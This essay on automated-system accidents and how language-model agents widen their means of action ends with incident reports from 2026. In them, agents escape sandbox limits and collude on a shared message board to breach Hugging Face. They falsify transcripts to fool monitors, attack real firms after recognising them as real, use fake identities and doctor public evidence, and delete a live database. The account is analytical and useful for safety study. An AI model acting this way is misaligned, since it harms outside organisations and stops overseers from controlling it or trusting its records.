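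### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. It could act on the world only by sending orders. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

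Knight Capital stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares already traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest the function after the change. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

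On 1 August 2012, the eighth server received orders carrying the flag and ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced over 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, averaging about 100 shares each, and no single trade of that size would have looked alarming. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, though it did not realise the whole loss within the 45 minutes.

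Knight had limits, but none could stop the total from growing. One control kept the price of an order within 9.5 percent of the best market quote. It did not restrict the number of orders, and it didn't apply to these 212, which had arrived before the market opened. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding that limit did not block further orders. The positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. A federal rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset capital thresholds. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

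Knight's staff could have intervened sooner. Before trading began, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails mentioning a "Power Peg disabled" error, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. As losses grew, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

### What made small commands dangerous

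Each accident started with a wrong input. Two were false sensor readings, and Knight's was a flag that meant one thing on seven servers and another on the eighth. Wrong inputs are common and usually harmless. The air data unit on the Qantas aircraft had produced similar spikes during a 30-minute period in 2006, with no reported effect on the flight path. The damage depended on what the controller did next and what it was connected to, because a stabiliser can overpower the elevator and an order router can commit a firm's entire capital.

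The speed of these systems limited people's chances to step in. The Qantas crew had two minutes between the first false data and the dive, but they received no instruction to switch off the faulty unit's air data. MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction, while the pilots were still working out what was wrong. Knight's system made roughly 90,000 more trades for every minute staff spent diagnosing the problem.

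The type of command also mattered. The A330's protective functions set the elevator to a position, so ordering a 10-degree deflection twice still gives 10 degrees. MCAS ordered movements, and SMARS ordered purchases and sales. The effects of these commands accumulate, so repeating a small one adds up to a large one.

A limit on each command needs no memory. A filter only has to check that the size of the command u is at most a. To limit the total to A, it must also keep a running sum S and allow the next command only if

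|S + u| ≤ A

Both failed controllers once had something like this memory. The pilots' trim switch reset it in MCAS, and Knight disconnected it from Power Peg in 2005. Keeping the sum correct is hard because the system must track what actually happened as well as what it commanded. Another part of Knight's software registered that the parent orders had been filled but never passed this information to SMARS.

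### Perrow and Leveson on accidents in whole systems

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he attributed this to two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that faults can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators can't understand at the time. *Tight coupling* means that each step follows the last so quickly and rigidly that there is no time or room to stop and recover, so the combined faults can cause an accident before anyone understands them.

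Perrow's argument doesn't depend on an open action space. A nuclear power station acts through valves, pumps and control rods, all of which its designers have listed. Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents, because every added device brings new interactions. Qantas 72 fits this warning, since a function meant to prevent a stall caused the dive. Knight fits it too, since a repair spread the fault to seven more servers.

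The 737 MAX fits Perrow's theory less well, because one faulty sensor misled one function, and a simulator test of repeated activations might well have exposed the danger. The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and airline travel has become much safer since 1984 even though aircraft have become more complex. The theory is better support for the claim that fixed actuators can lead to catastrophe than for the claim that catastrophe is inevitable.

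Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents happen when a system as a whole fails to enforce the constraints that keep it safe, which can happen even when every component works as specified. The MCAS software, for example, met Boeing's requirements. Leveson counts pilots, managers and regulators as controllers, along with computers, and argues that each acts on a model of the situation that may be wrong. MCAS received a false angle-of-attack reading, the Lion Air pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, and Boeing assumed in its assessment that pilots would respond faster than they did.

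In Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, engineers ask whether a command could cause harm if it is missing, is given when it is unsafe, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. MCAS gave a command when it was unsafe, and Power Peg went on too long. Engineers could have asked both questions before the accidents, because they already had the list of commands.

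Leveson and Perrow disagree about whether good design can prevent such accidents, but in both of their accounts a system can cause a catastrophe without inventing a new way to act. The three cases support this.

### How far the fixed actuators still helped

Fixed actuators made these accidents easier to contain and repair. Engineers already knew how the systems could cause harm, even though they had missed the sequence of events that led to it. Airbus had listed a false pitch-down among its hazards, and Boeing had rated the hazard of an unwanted MCAS activation. As a result, the remedies were short. Boeing limited the number of activations, Airbus rewrote a filter, and Knight needed a rule against trading more shares than an order specified.

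Each actuator's connections also limited how much harm it could do. MCAS could crash the aircraft it was installed in, but it could not control another aircraft or disable the switch that cut power to the trim motor. SMARS could ruin Knight and move prices, but it could not trade through another broker's account.

Once disconnected, a controller could no longer contribute to an accident. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault. They cut power to the trim motor and landed safely. In December 2008, another Qantas A330 developed the data-spike fault. By then Airbus had issued a procedure for it. The crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

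This defence is weakest for the Ethiopian flight. Its crew also cut power to the trim motor, and the next MCAS command had no effect, but the stabiliser stayed where the earlier commands had left it. At the aircraft's speed, air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The power came back on shortly before the crash, probably because the pilots wanted to use the electric trim, and MCAS activated again. Stopping a controller does not undo its earlier actions, and Knight likewise still had to get rid of billions of dollars' worth of shares.

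The limit on the extent of harm applied to each aircraft separately, but Boeing had installed the same software in several hundred of them. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser, and the fleet kept flying. Investigators knew the actuator, the faulty input and the switch that would disconnect MCAS, but a second crash still killed 157 people 132 days after the first. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

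## How does a language-model agent gain new means of action?

MCAS and Knight Capital's order router had the same means of action on the day they failed as on the day engineers installed them. A language-model agent's means of action can change between tasks or during one. Developers and users make most of these changes on purpose to make the agent more useful, but each change reduces how much engineers can list and check beforehand.

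### From a menu to free text

Suppose an online shop with 10,000 orders uses an agent to handle refunds. At first, the harness offers three tools, which look up an order, refund it in full, or pass it to a member of staff. Each tool takes only an order number, so there are 30,000 possible calls. If the payment system refuses to refund the same order twice, the most the shop can lose is the total value of the orders, whatever model the agent uses.

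The shop then adds a tool that sends an e-mail, with the address and the text as arguments. The agent can now ask a courier where a parcel is or promise a customer a replacement. The shop can still list the agent's tools, but it cannot list every message the agent might send, and the effect of a message depends on who reads it.

A web browser is a much broader tool of the same kind, since it works on any site that accepts the agent's clicks and text. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) calls such tools *general-purpose* and contrasts them with *narrow-purpose* ones, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency. A regulator can tell what the transfer tool is for and what could go wrong with it. Permission to use a browser, however, allows the agent to download malware as well as files the task needs.

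### Code as the action

The third step lets the model write a program as its action. Under the original menu, refunding every order in a late shipment takes one call per order. A single program can go through all the orders, check each delivery date and refund the late ones. The shop can no longer list every possible action in advance. A person who approves the program is approving whatever it does with data that neither the person nor the model has seen yet.

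Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, compared Python code with two kinds of structured call, one in plain text and one in JSON, a common data format, as ways for a language model to call tools. The 82 tasks covered areas such as finance and travel planning, and typically required several calls to several tools. Each of the 17 models had up to ten turns per task and saw no worked examples.

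The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent of the tasks with code, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with code and more than 7.5 with text or JSON. Code probably worked better on these longer tasks because it let the model combine calls, store intermediate results and repeat steps. Greater familiarity with code doesn't explain the advantage, since the same model did better with JSON than with code, 82.7 percent to 76.7, in a separate test where each action was a single call.

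Weak models gained little from using code. The best open-source model in the test solved 13.4 percent of the tasks with code and 15.9 percent with JSON. An open action space helps only a model that can program well enough to use it, which is partly why developers had less reason to offer one before models improved.

### Tools that the agent writes and keeps

If the shop's agent saves its refund program and runs it again the following week, its list of tools starts to change. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) distinguishes systems that accumulate the tools they make, such as the game-playing agent Voyager, from those whose self-made tools are short-lived. The paper also describes a design in which a background process merges, sorts and deletes saved tools, so an agent may start a task with different tools from those it had at the end of the previous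 one.

DynaSaur, whose potentially infinite action set A∗ appeared earlier, was an early test of such a library. The agent wrote a one-line description of each function it created, and could later retrieve the ten saved functions whose descriptions best matched a query. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on GAIA, a benchmark of short-answer questions that can require browsing, reading files and many steps of reasoning. They let the agent build a library on one set of questions, froze the library and tested the agent on another set. With the model GPT-4o, it answered 38.2 percent correctly, compared with 29.0 percent for the best rival they re-ran on the same model and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o without any agent software.

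They also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered:

| Tools made by people | Agent can write functions | Agent keeps functions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 35.2% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 38.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 41.8% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 23.0% |

Letting the agent write and keep functions added 6.7 percentage points to its score. Human-made tools, including a web browser and a file reader, added 18.8. The self-made functions helped most on the hardest questions, raising the score from 11.5 to 26.9 percent, but there were few such questions and the researchers could not afford to measure how much scores varied by chance. They also examined 22 questions that only the agent with self-made functions answered correctly. In 13 of them, the other agent failed because it lacked a suitable tool.

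By November 2025, an agent could start with only a shell. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed only the prompts of an existing agent of about 100 lines of code. They added instructions for writing a tool as a script and, after each step, a message asking the model to consider whether making one would help. They tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

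| Model | Problems solved with the shell alone | Problems solved with self-made tools | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

The improvement is modest but appears with every model. A shell can already run any script, so these tools added nothing to what the agent could do in principle, but they made it more likely to reach states already within its reachable set. An engineer who considers only what is possible will miss this effect. For example, the standard command for editing files, sed, reports success even when it fails to find the text it was meant to replace, which can mislead the model. The editor the agent made for itself printed a warning. Another tool displayed library catalogue records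 in readable form.

*Tool-Genesis* (2026) reports that leading models struggled to produce precise interfaces or working logic when they had one attempt and only an abstract description of what was needed. Live-SWE-agent avoids part of this difficulty because it can run a tool, read the error and revise the tool. The *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (January 2026) judged that the systems most similar to its own were still confined to particular domains and couldn't reuse their tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that adding tools can make an agent more brittle unless someone validates and documents them and the agent can still select the right one.

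### Agents that rewrite their own harness

An agent that can edit files can also edit the program that runs it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a pair

A = (θ, Σ)

in which θ is the model's trained parameters and Σ is the harness, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The model stays fixed while the harness changes from one generation to the next:

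Aₜ₊₁ = IMPROVE(A₀, …, Aₜ; Sₜ)

Here Sₜ is whatever information guides the change, such as test results or criticism of earlier attempts. Because Σ is ordinary source code, a reviewer can read each revision before running it, but reading it doesn't establish how capable the new agent will be. If the control logic includes the rule for stopping or requesting approval, the agent can edit that limit on its own behavior.

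*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports that an agent called SICA raised its score on a random sample of SWE-bench Verified from 17 to 53 percent by editing its own code. Much of the early improvement came from features that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper to run. SICA's developers struggled to get it to propose modifications that were both new and feasible.

Rewriting the harness in advance has so far been an expensive way to get such gains. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000. Xia and colleagues compared Live-SWE-agent, which makes its tools during the task, with published results for three self-improving agents on 60 problems. Live-SWE-agent solved 39, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 and SICA 30. Sixty problems are too few to rank the systems with confidence, but the results don't suggest that an agent needs a long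 period of self-modification to benefit from an open action space.

Coding agents can also build other agents. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether they can create, modify and optimise an agent to a user's specification, then freezes the result and evaluates it on cases the builder has not seen. A related benchmark, AIE-Bench, limits which parts of the target agent the builder may change. Self-modification can therefore be bounded, provided the boundary lies outside the part being modified.

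### Software, access, money and helpers

An agent that installs software gains abilities that someone else has programmed. Wang and colleagues list this as an advantage of code, because a model can use existing Python packages to process data or train another model without waiting for a developer to make a tool. The shop's refund agent could install a package that reads scanned receipts, though its maker may later change what the package does.

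Other agents increasingly help to write such software. Stein studied servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which are programs that offer one or more tools to agents through a standard connection. The share of new servers with detectable signs of AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. People may still have come up with the ideas for most of these tools, but the number of new tools depends less and less on how fast people can program.

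An agent can often reach the same service in more than one way. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or through code with an access token. If an operator removes the dedicated tool, the other two routes remain open. A list of the agent's credentials also goes out of date whenever a user supplies a new password. Agents have also obtained access that nobody offered them, but in ordinary use they can ask for it.

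An agent with a payment tool can also rent more computers. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

Finally, an agent can delegate to people or other agents. The refund agent might call the courier or send a disputed case to the courier's own agent. The shop can log the request, but it has no list of what the courier's staff or software can do in response.

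### What deployed agents can do

Stein's survey covers 177,436 public tools from November 2024 to February 2026 and sorts them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Downloads serve as a rough measure of use.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (reads data) | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning (analyses data) | 13.4% | 3.3% |
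| Action (changes something) | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow-purpose | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |

The first three rows classify the tools one way, and the last two classify them another way. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months, mainly because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

Download figures count installations and don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures and had to assume that each installation used every tool on a server equally. Software developers are also over-represented. The figures are better evidence of a change in what developers want to try than of how often agents act.

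Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic used its Claude models to classify the calls and found that they sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so it treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

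Action tools can make up a high share of tools even when few calls are irreversible, because people can usually undo an action such as editing a file. But about 8,000 calls in this sample, or 0.8 percent, were still irreversible. Anthropic also had to judge each call by itself and could not reconstruct the sequence it belonged to. Knight Capital's losses came from millions of trades that would each have looked harmless, and this kind of study couldn't detect a similar pattern among agents.

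The breadth of the action space varies by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents from public information. Twenty support MCP. All five browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages, and four agents that run in a terminal edit files and execute commands. The 13 agents for business workflows tend to have narrower action spaces, and eight of them act through connections for tasks such as updating customer records. The Index can't be used to determine how common open action spaces are among all agents, because it included only general-purpose systems that could choose their own tools and make changes on a computer.

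### The pressure to open the action space

One reason for opening the action space is to reduce manual work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that programming every action by hand takes too much work when tasks vary widely. Xia and colleagues make the same point about harnesses, which have too many possible designs for anyone to test. With a general-purpose tool, the model does this work instead.

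Gwern Branwen argues more broadly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete AI "tools" that only give advice, for both economic and technical reasons. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but does not drive the car. Branwen was answering Holden Karnofsky's 2011 proposal that developers could avoid much of the danger from AI by building such tools.

The economic reason is that people are slow. Suppose human review takes up a fraction h of the time a process needs, and engineers make everything else k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

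1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If human review takes half of a process's time and a machine makes the rest ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster. Review then takes 91 percent of the remaining time, so removing it would make the process another 11 times faster. As long as the review takes the same time, even a much faster machine can't make the process more than twice as fast as it was originally. The machine's owner therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the machine improves.

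The technical reason is that an agent can do everything a tool can, since it can always confine itself to giving advice. If A is the set of advice-only outputs, A⁺ is a larger set that includes actions, and V(a) is the value of choosing a, then

max V over A⁺ ≥ max V over A

Branwen adds that the ability to act improves learning, because a system can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. He says the inequality holds under certain conditions, including that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to persist.

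More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?* repeats the commercial part of the argument, that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The download figures and the behaviour of individual users both fit this prediction. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on GitHub, a site for hosting code, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

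The evidence is weaker for the claim that a larger action space is always at least as good. The inequality compares the best possible choice from each action space, but a real model may choose worse when it has more options. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports better results on three benchmarks when each recurring type of task had its own small, lasting set of tools, chosen by how useful their past outputs had been. Xia and colleagues warn that offering every possible tool can overwhelm and mislead an agent. A developer who knows the task in advance may therefore choose a small set of tools because it works better, regardless of its effect on safety.

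Branwen's economic argument is also more about removing people than about giving agents new means of action. Knight Capital's router made trades without human approval but could do nothing else. HubSpot Breeze, one of the business products in the Index, can also act without approval while having limited tools. Its agents work mainly on a customer's internal databases, and the customer's settings determine which tools they may use. The agents require approval by default, but the customer can set them to start automatically when a record changes and to act without approval. For a repetitive task like this, a business can save the reviewer's time without giving the agent a shell.

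Narrow menus of actions remain common. Almost 86 percent of the tools Stein counted are narrow-purpose. In high-stakes occupations, tools typically support the less risky parts of the job. A medical tool, for example, may process images but not authorise prescriptions. Stein also cites a survey in which 68 percent of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. Open action spaces are most common in software development, where tasks vary widely and people can test the result before they use it. Software tools account for 90 percent of server downloads. Branwen's argument is a better guide to the direction of change than to how far each industry will go.

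### Would a planning tool recommend its own conversion?

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on competition. Suppose a user asks an advice-only system for the best realistic plan to achieve some goal with the user's resources. The system is one of those resources, and may be the most capable. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the system into an agent that pursues it. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might only have the user consult the system often and follow its advice, making the system an agent in effect.

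One commenter objected that a tool with a finite task would finish it and stop, just as Google Maps doesn't send a driver to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't restrict what the plan contains. This is correct, but the argument requires a system that counts itself among the available resources and can predict what it would do as an agent. It also requires a measure of the "best" plan that gives too little weight to the user's reasons for wanting only advice. A route planner that compares only roads meets none of these conditions. Commenters on the post ended up treating the argument as valid for a toy example and left open how far it extends to real systems.

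Experiments with current agents offer only indirect evidence about whether they tend to widen their means of action spontaneously, and some of it counts against such a tendency. Xia and colleagues found that the model did not reliably design useful tools unless they reminded it after each step to consider making one. The models they tested could widen their own means of action but often didn't do so unprompted, even when it would have helped with the task.

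Requests for access are closer to what Armstrong describes. When Anthropic sorted the reasons why Claude Code stopped work on its own, 12 percent of the stops were to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Claude Code is already an agent, and most of these requests may be entirely reasonable, since a program can't update a database without the password. But they show how an agent can recommend an increase in its own powers while aiming only to finish its task. A user who wants the task finished has a reason to agree, and a password supplied for one job may still be available for the next.

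## What have agents done with means nobody intended them to have?

A user can refuse when Claude Code requests a password, but in 2026 several organisations documented agents that took access without asking. Most of the well-documented cases happened during cybersecurity tests, in which the agent's task was to break into something. The largest case, however, followed from behaviour that first appeared on ordinary tasks.

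### Notes in a shared software store

OpenAI trains and tests its models in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that execute the models' tool calls. In May 2026, many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory itself could reach the internet. The following account of May and June comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

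On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't open. OpenAI had accidentally set it an impossible task. The agent searched at length for a solution and tried to reach the outside world by compromising Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't access, so it wrote a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. More agents found such notes and added their own. They didn't need a security flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, relying partly on information from the notes.

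*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. The agents generated so much traffic that Artifactory failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

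### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Those tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which the agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board in Artifactory.

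Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

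Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they were obtained. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, so they spent days trying to get around that check.

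The agents turned to Hugging Face in their search for clues about this scorer. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They worked partly from a test environment they had taken over from a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

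Hugging Face cut off access for OpenAI's agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs, and the next day the company linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to its agents.

The agents gained most of their new means by acquiring credentials, other people's computers and the help of other agents. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

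The agents also extended their action space by leaving tools on the board for others to use. One tool made an agent's transcript show a different command from the one that had run. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined. All the entries they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. Certification assumes that a controller cannot alter its own limiter, and a developer who relies on transcripts to decide when to stop an agent must similarly assume that agents cannot alter the transcripts.

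### When the connection was already open

After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations by three Claude models. Each model was asked to find a flag on another computer and told in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the environment was connected to the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other.

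In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but continued the attack.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry of Python software. It needed an account to do this, and at one point tried to get money for a phone number to register one. The package ran on 15 real systems and was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that the agent had not targeted, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

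The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. By the time Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

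In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

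AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no real-world harm from the runs but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. The agents already had a route to the outside world, and the new means they sought were false identities and a person who could approve their code.

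### WorkOS, PocketOS and Medicare

In a similar case in the autumn, WorkOS, which provides software services to developers, traced a theft of customer data to a single researcher. The researcher was testing ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to look for security weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), WorkOS said the agent had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the company unintentionally.

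An AI agent gained access to an internal WorkOS sales application that held business contacts and summaries of customer conversations. Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* dates the first confirmed access to 25 October and the bulk download to 30 October, the day WorkOS discovered the problem. The company had exposed the application to the internet with a predictable login and no limit on the number of requests. WorkOS then closed outside access, and the researcher reported deleting the data without sharing it.

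An independent firm matched the researcher's records to WorkOS's logs, which is good evidence that this agent took the data. The evidence that it escaped is weaker, because neither WorkOS nor the researcher has published how it left its test environment. WorkOS's logs would look the same whether the agent defeated a well-isolated sandbox or ran in a badly isolated one.

Attackers also use ARTEX deliberately. Help Net Security cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that one group used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person directing the agents at key points. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders went on to act inside nine of them. In such attacks, an agent that acquires a stolen password is doing what its operator intended.

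Agents have also used unintended means during everyday work. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to its founder, as reported by ITPro, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem and used an access token to delete the company's live database and all the backups stored with it, in one call that took nine seconds. The token already carried the authority to delete live data, so the agent didn't have to break through anything. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder blames an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards.

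OpenAI's agents also affected many organisations besides Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, including an agent that accessed a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised. An analysis by Asymmetric Security, an outside firm, found that agents had tried to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and from the United Nations' trade and development body. When they met restrictions, they went through outside web services and created disposable e-mail accounts. These targets suggest that the agents were looking for statistics rather than carrying out a hacking exercise. The record is incomplete because some of the evidence was lost when the disposable accounts expired after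 48 hours.

### How rare were these events?

Three of the cases come with a count of the runs or agents involved.

| Test | Runs or agents | Number that acted against outsiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Tens of thousands of agents | About 700 | At most 3.5%, if there were at least 20,000 agents |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | 141,006 runs | 6 | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,500 |
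| AISI, all seven models | 122 runs | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 runs | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 runs | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 runs | 0 | 0% |

AISI's rate is about 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two figures measure different things. AISI gave every agent an internet connection. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, so the rate among agents with a working connection was probably higher than 1 in 23,500. AISI's figure also includes attempts, while Anthropic's includes only successful break-ins. AISI's sample is small, and one agent took most of the 19 actions in a single line of activity.

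A low rate per run gives limited reassurance when a developer launches many runs. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of breaking out, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 23,500 and n at 20,000, the result is about 57 percent. The formula also assumes that agents act independently, but the agents at OpenAI did not. Once one agent posted a working method, the others did not need to discover it. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 percent joined in.

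The counts also cover only what investigators have looked for. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and it found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search in July. OpenAI's count of affected organisations may rise, since Information Age describes a continuing review of about 50 petabytes of data that costs more than US$500,000 a day. WorkOS and PocketOS each have one known event, with no count of similar runs in which nothing went wrong.

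### The dispute over misconfiguration

Anthropic regards its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models had instructions to attack a target and false information about where they were. Much of this argument also applies to the other tests. OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards that customers' agents run with, and OpenAI's benchmark included tasks with no legitimate solution. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of that benchmark, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI found that in a number of its runs, a faulty prompt had made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agents went beyond the intended scope. AISI had also never told the agents to leave real people alone.

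The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators went further and suggested the incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful products. That seems unlikely, because Hugging Face reported the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

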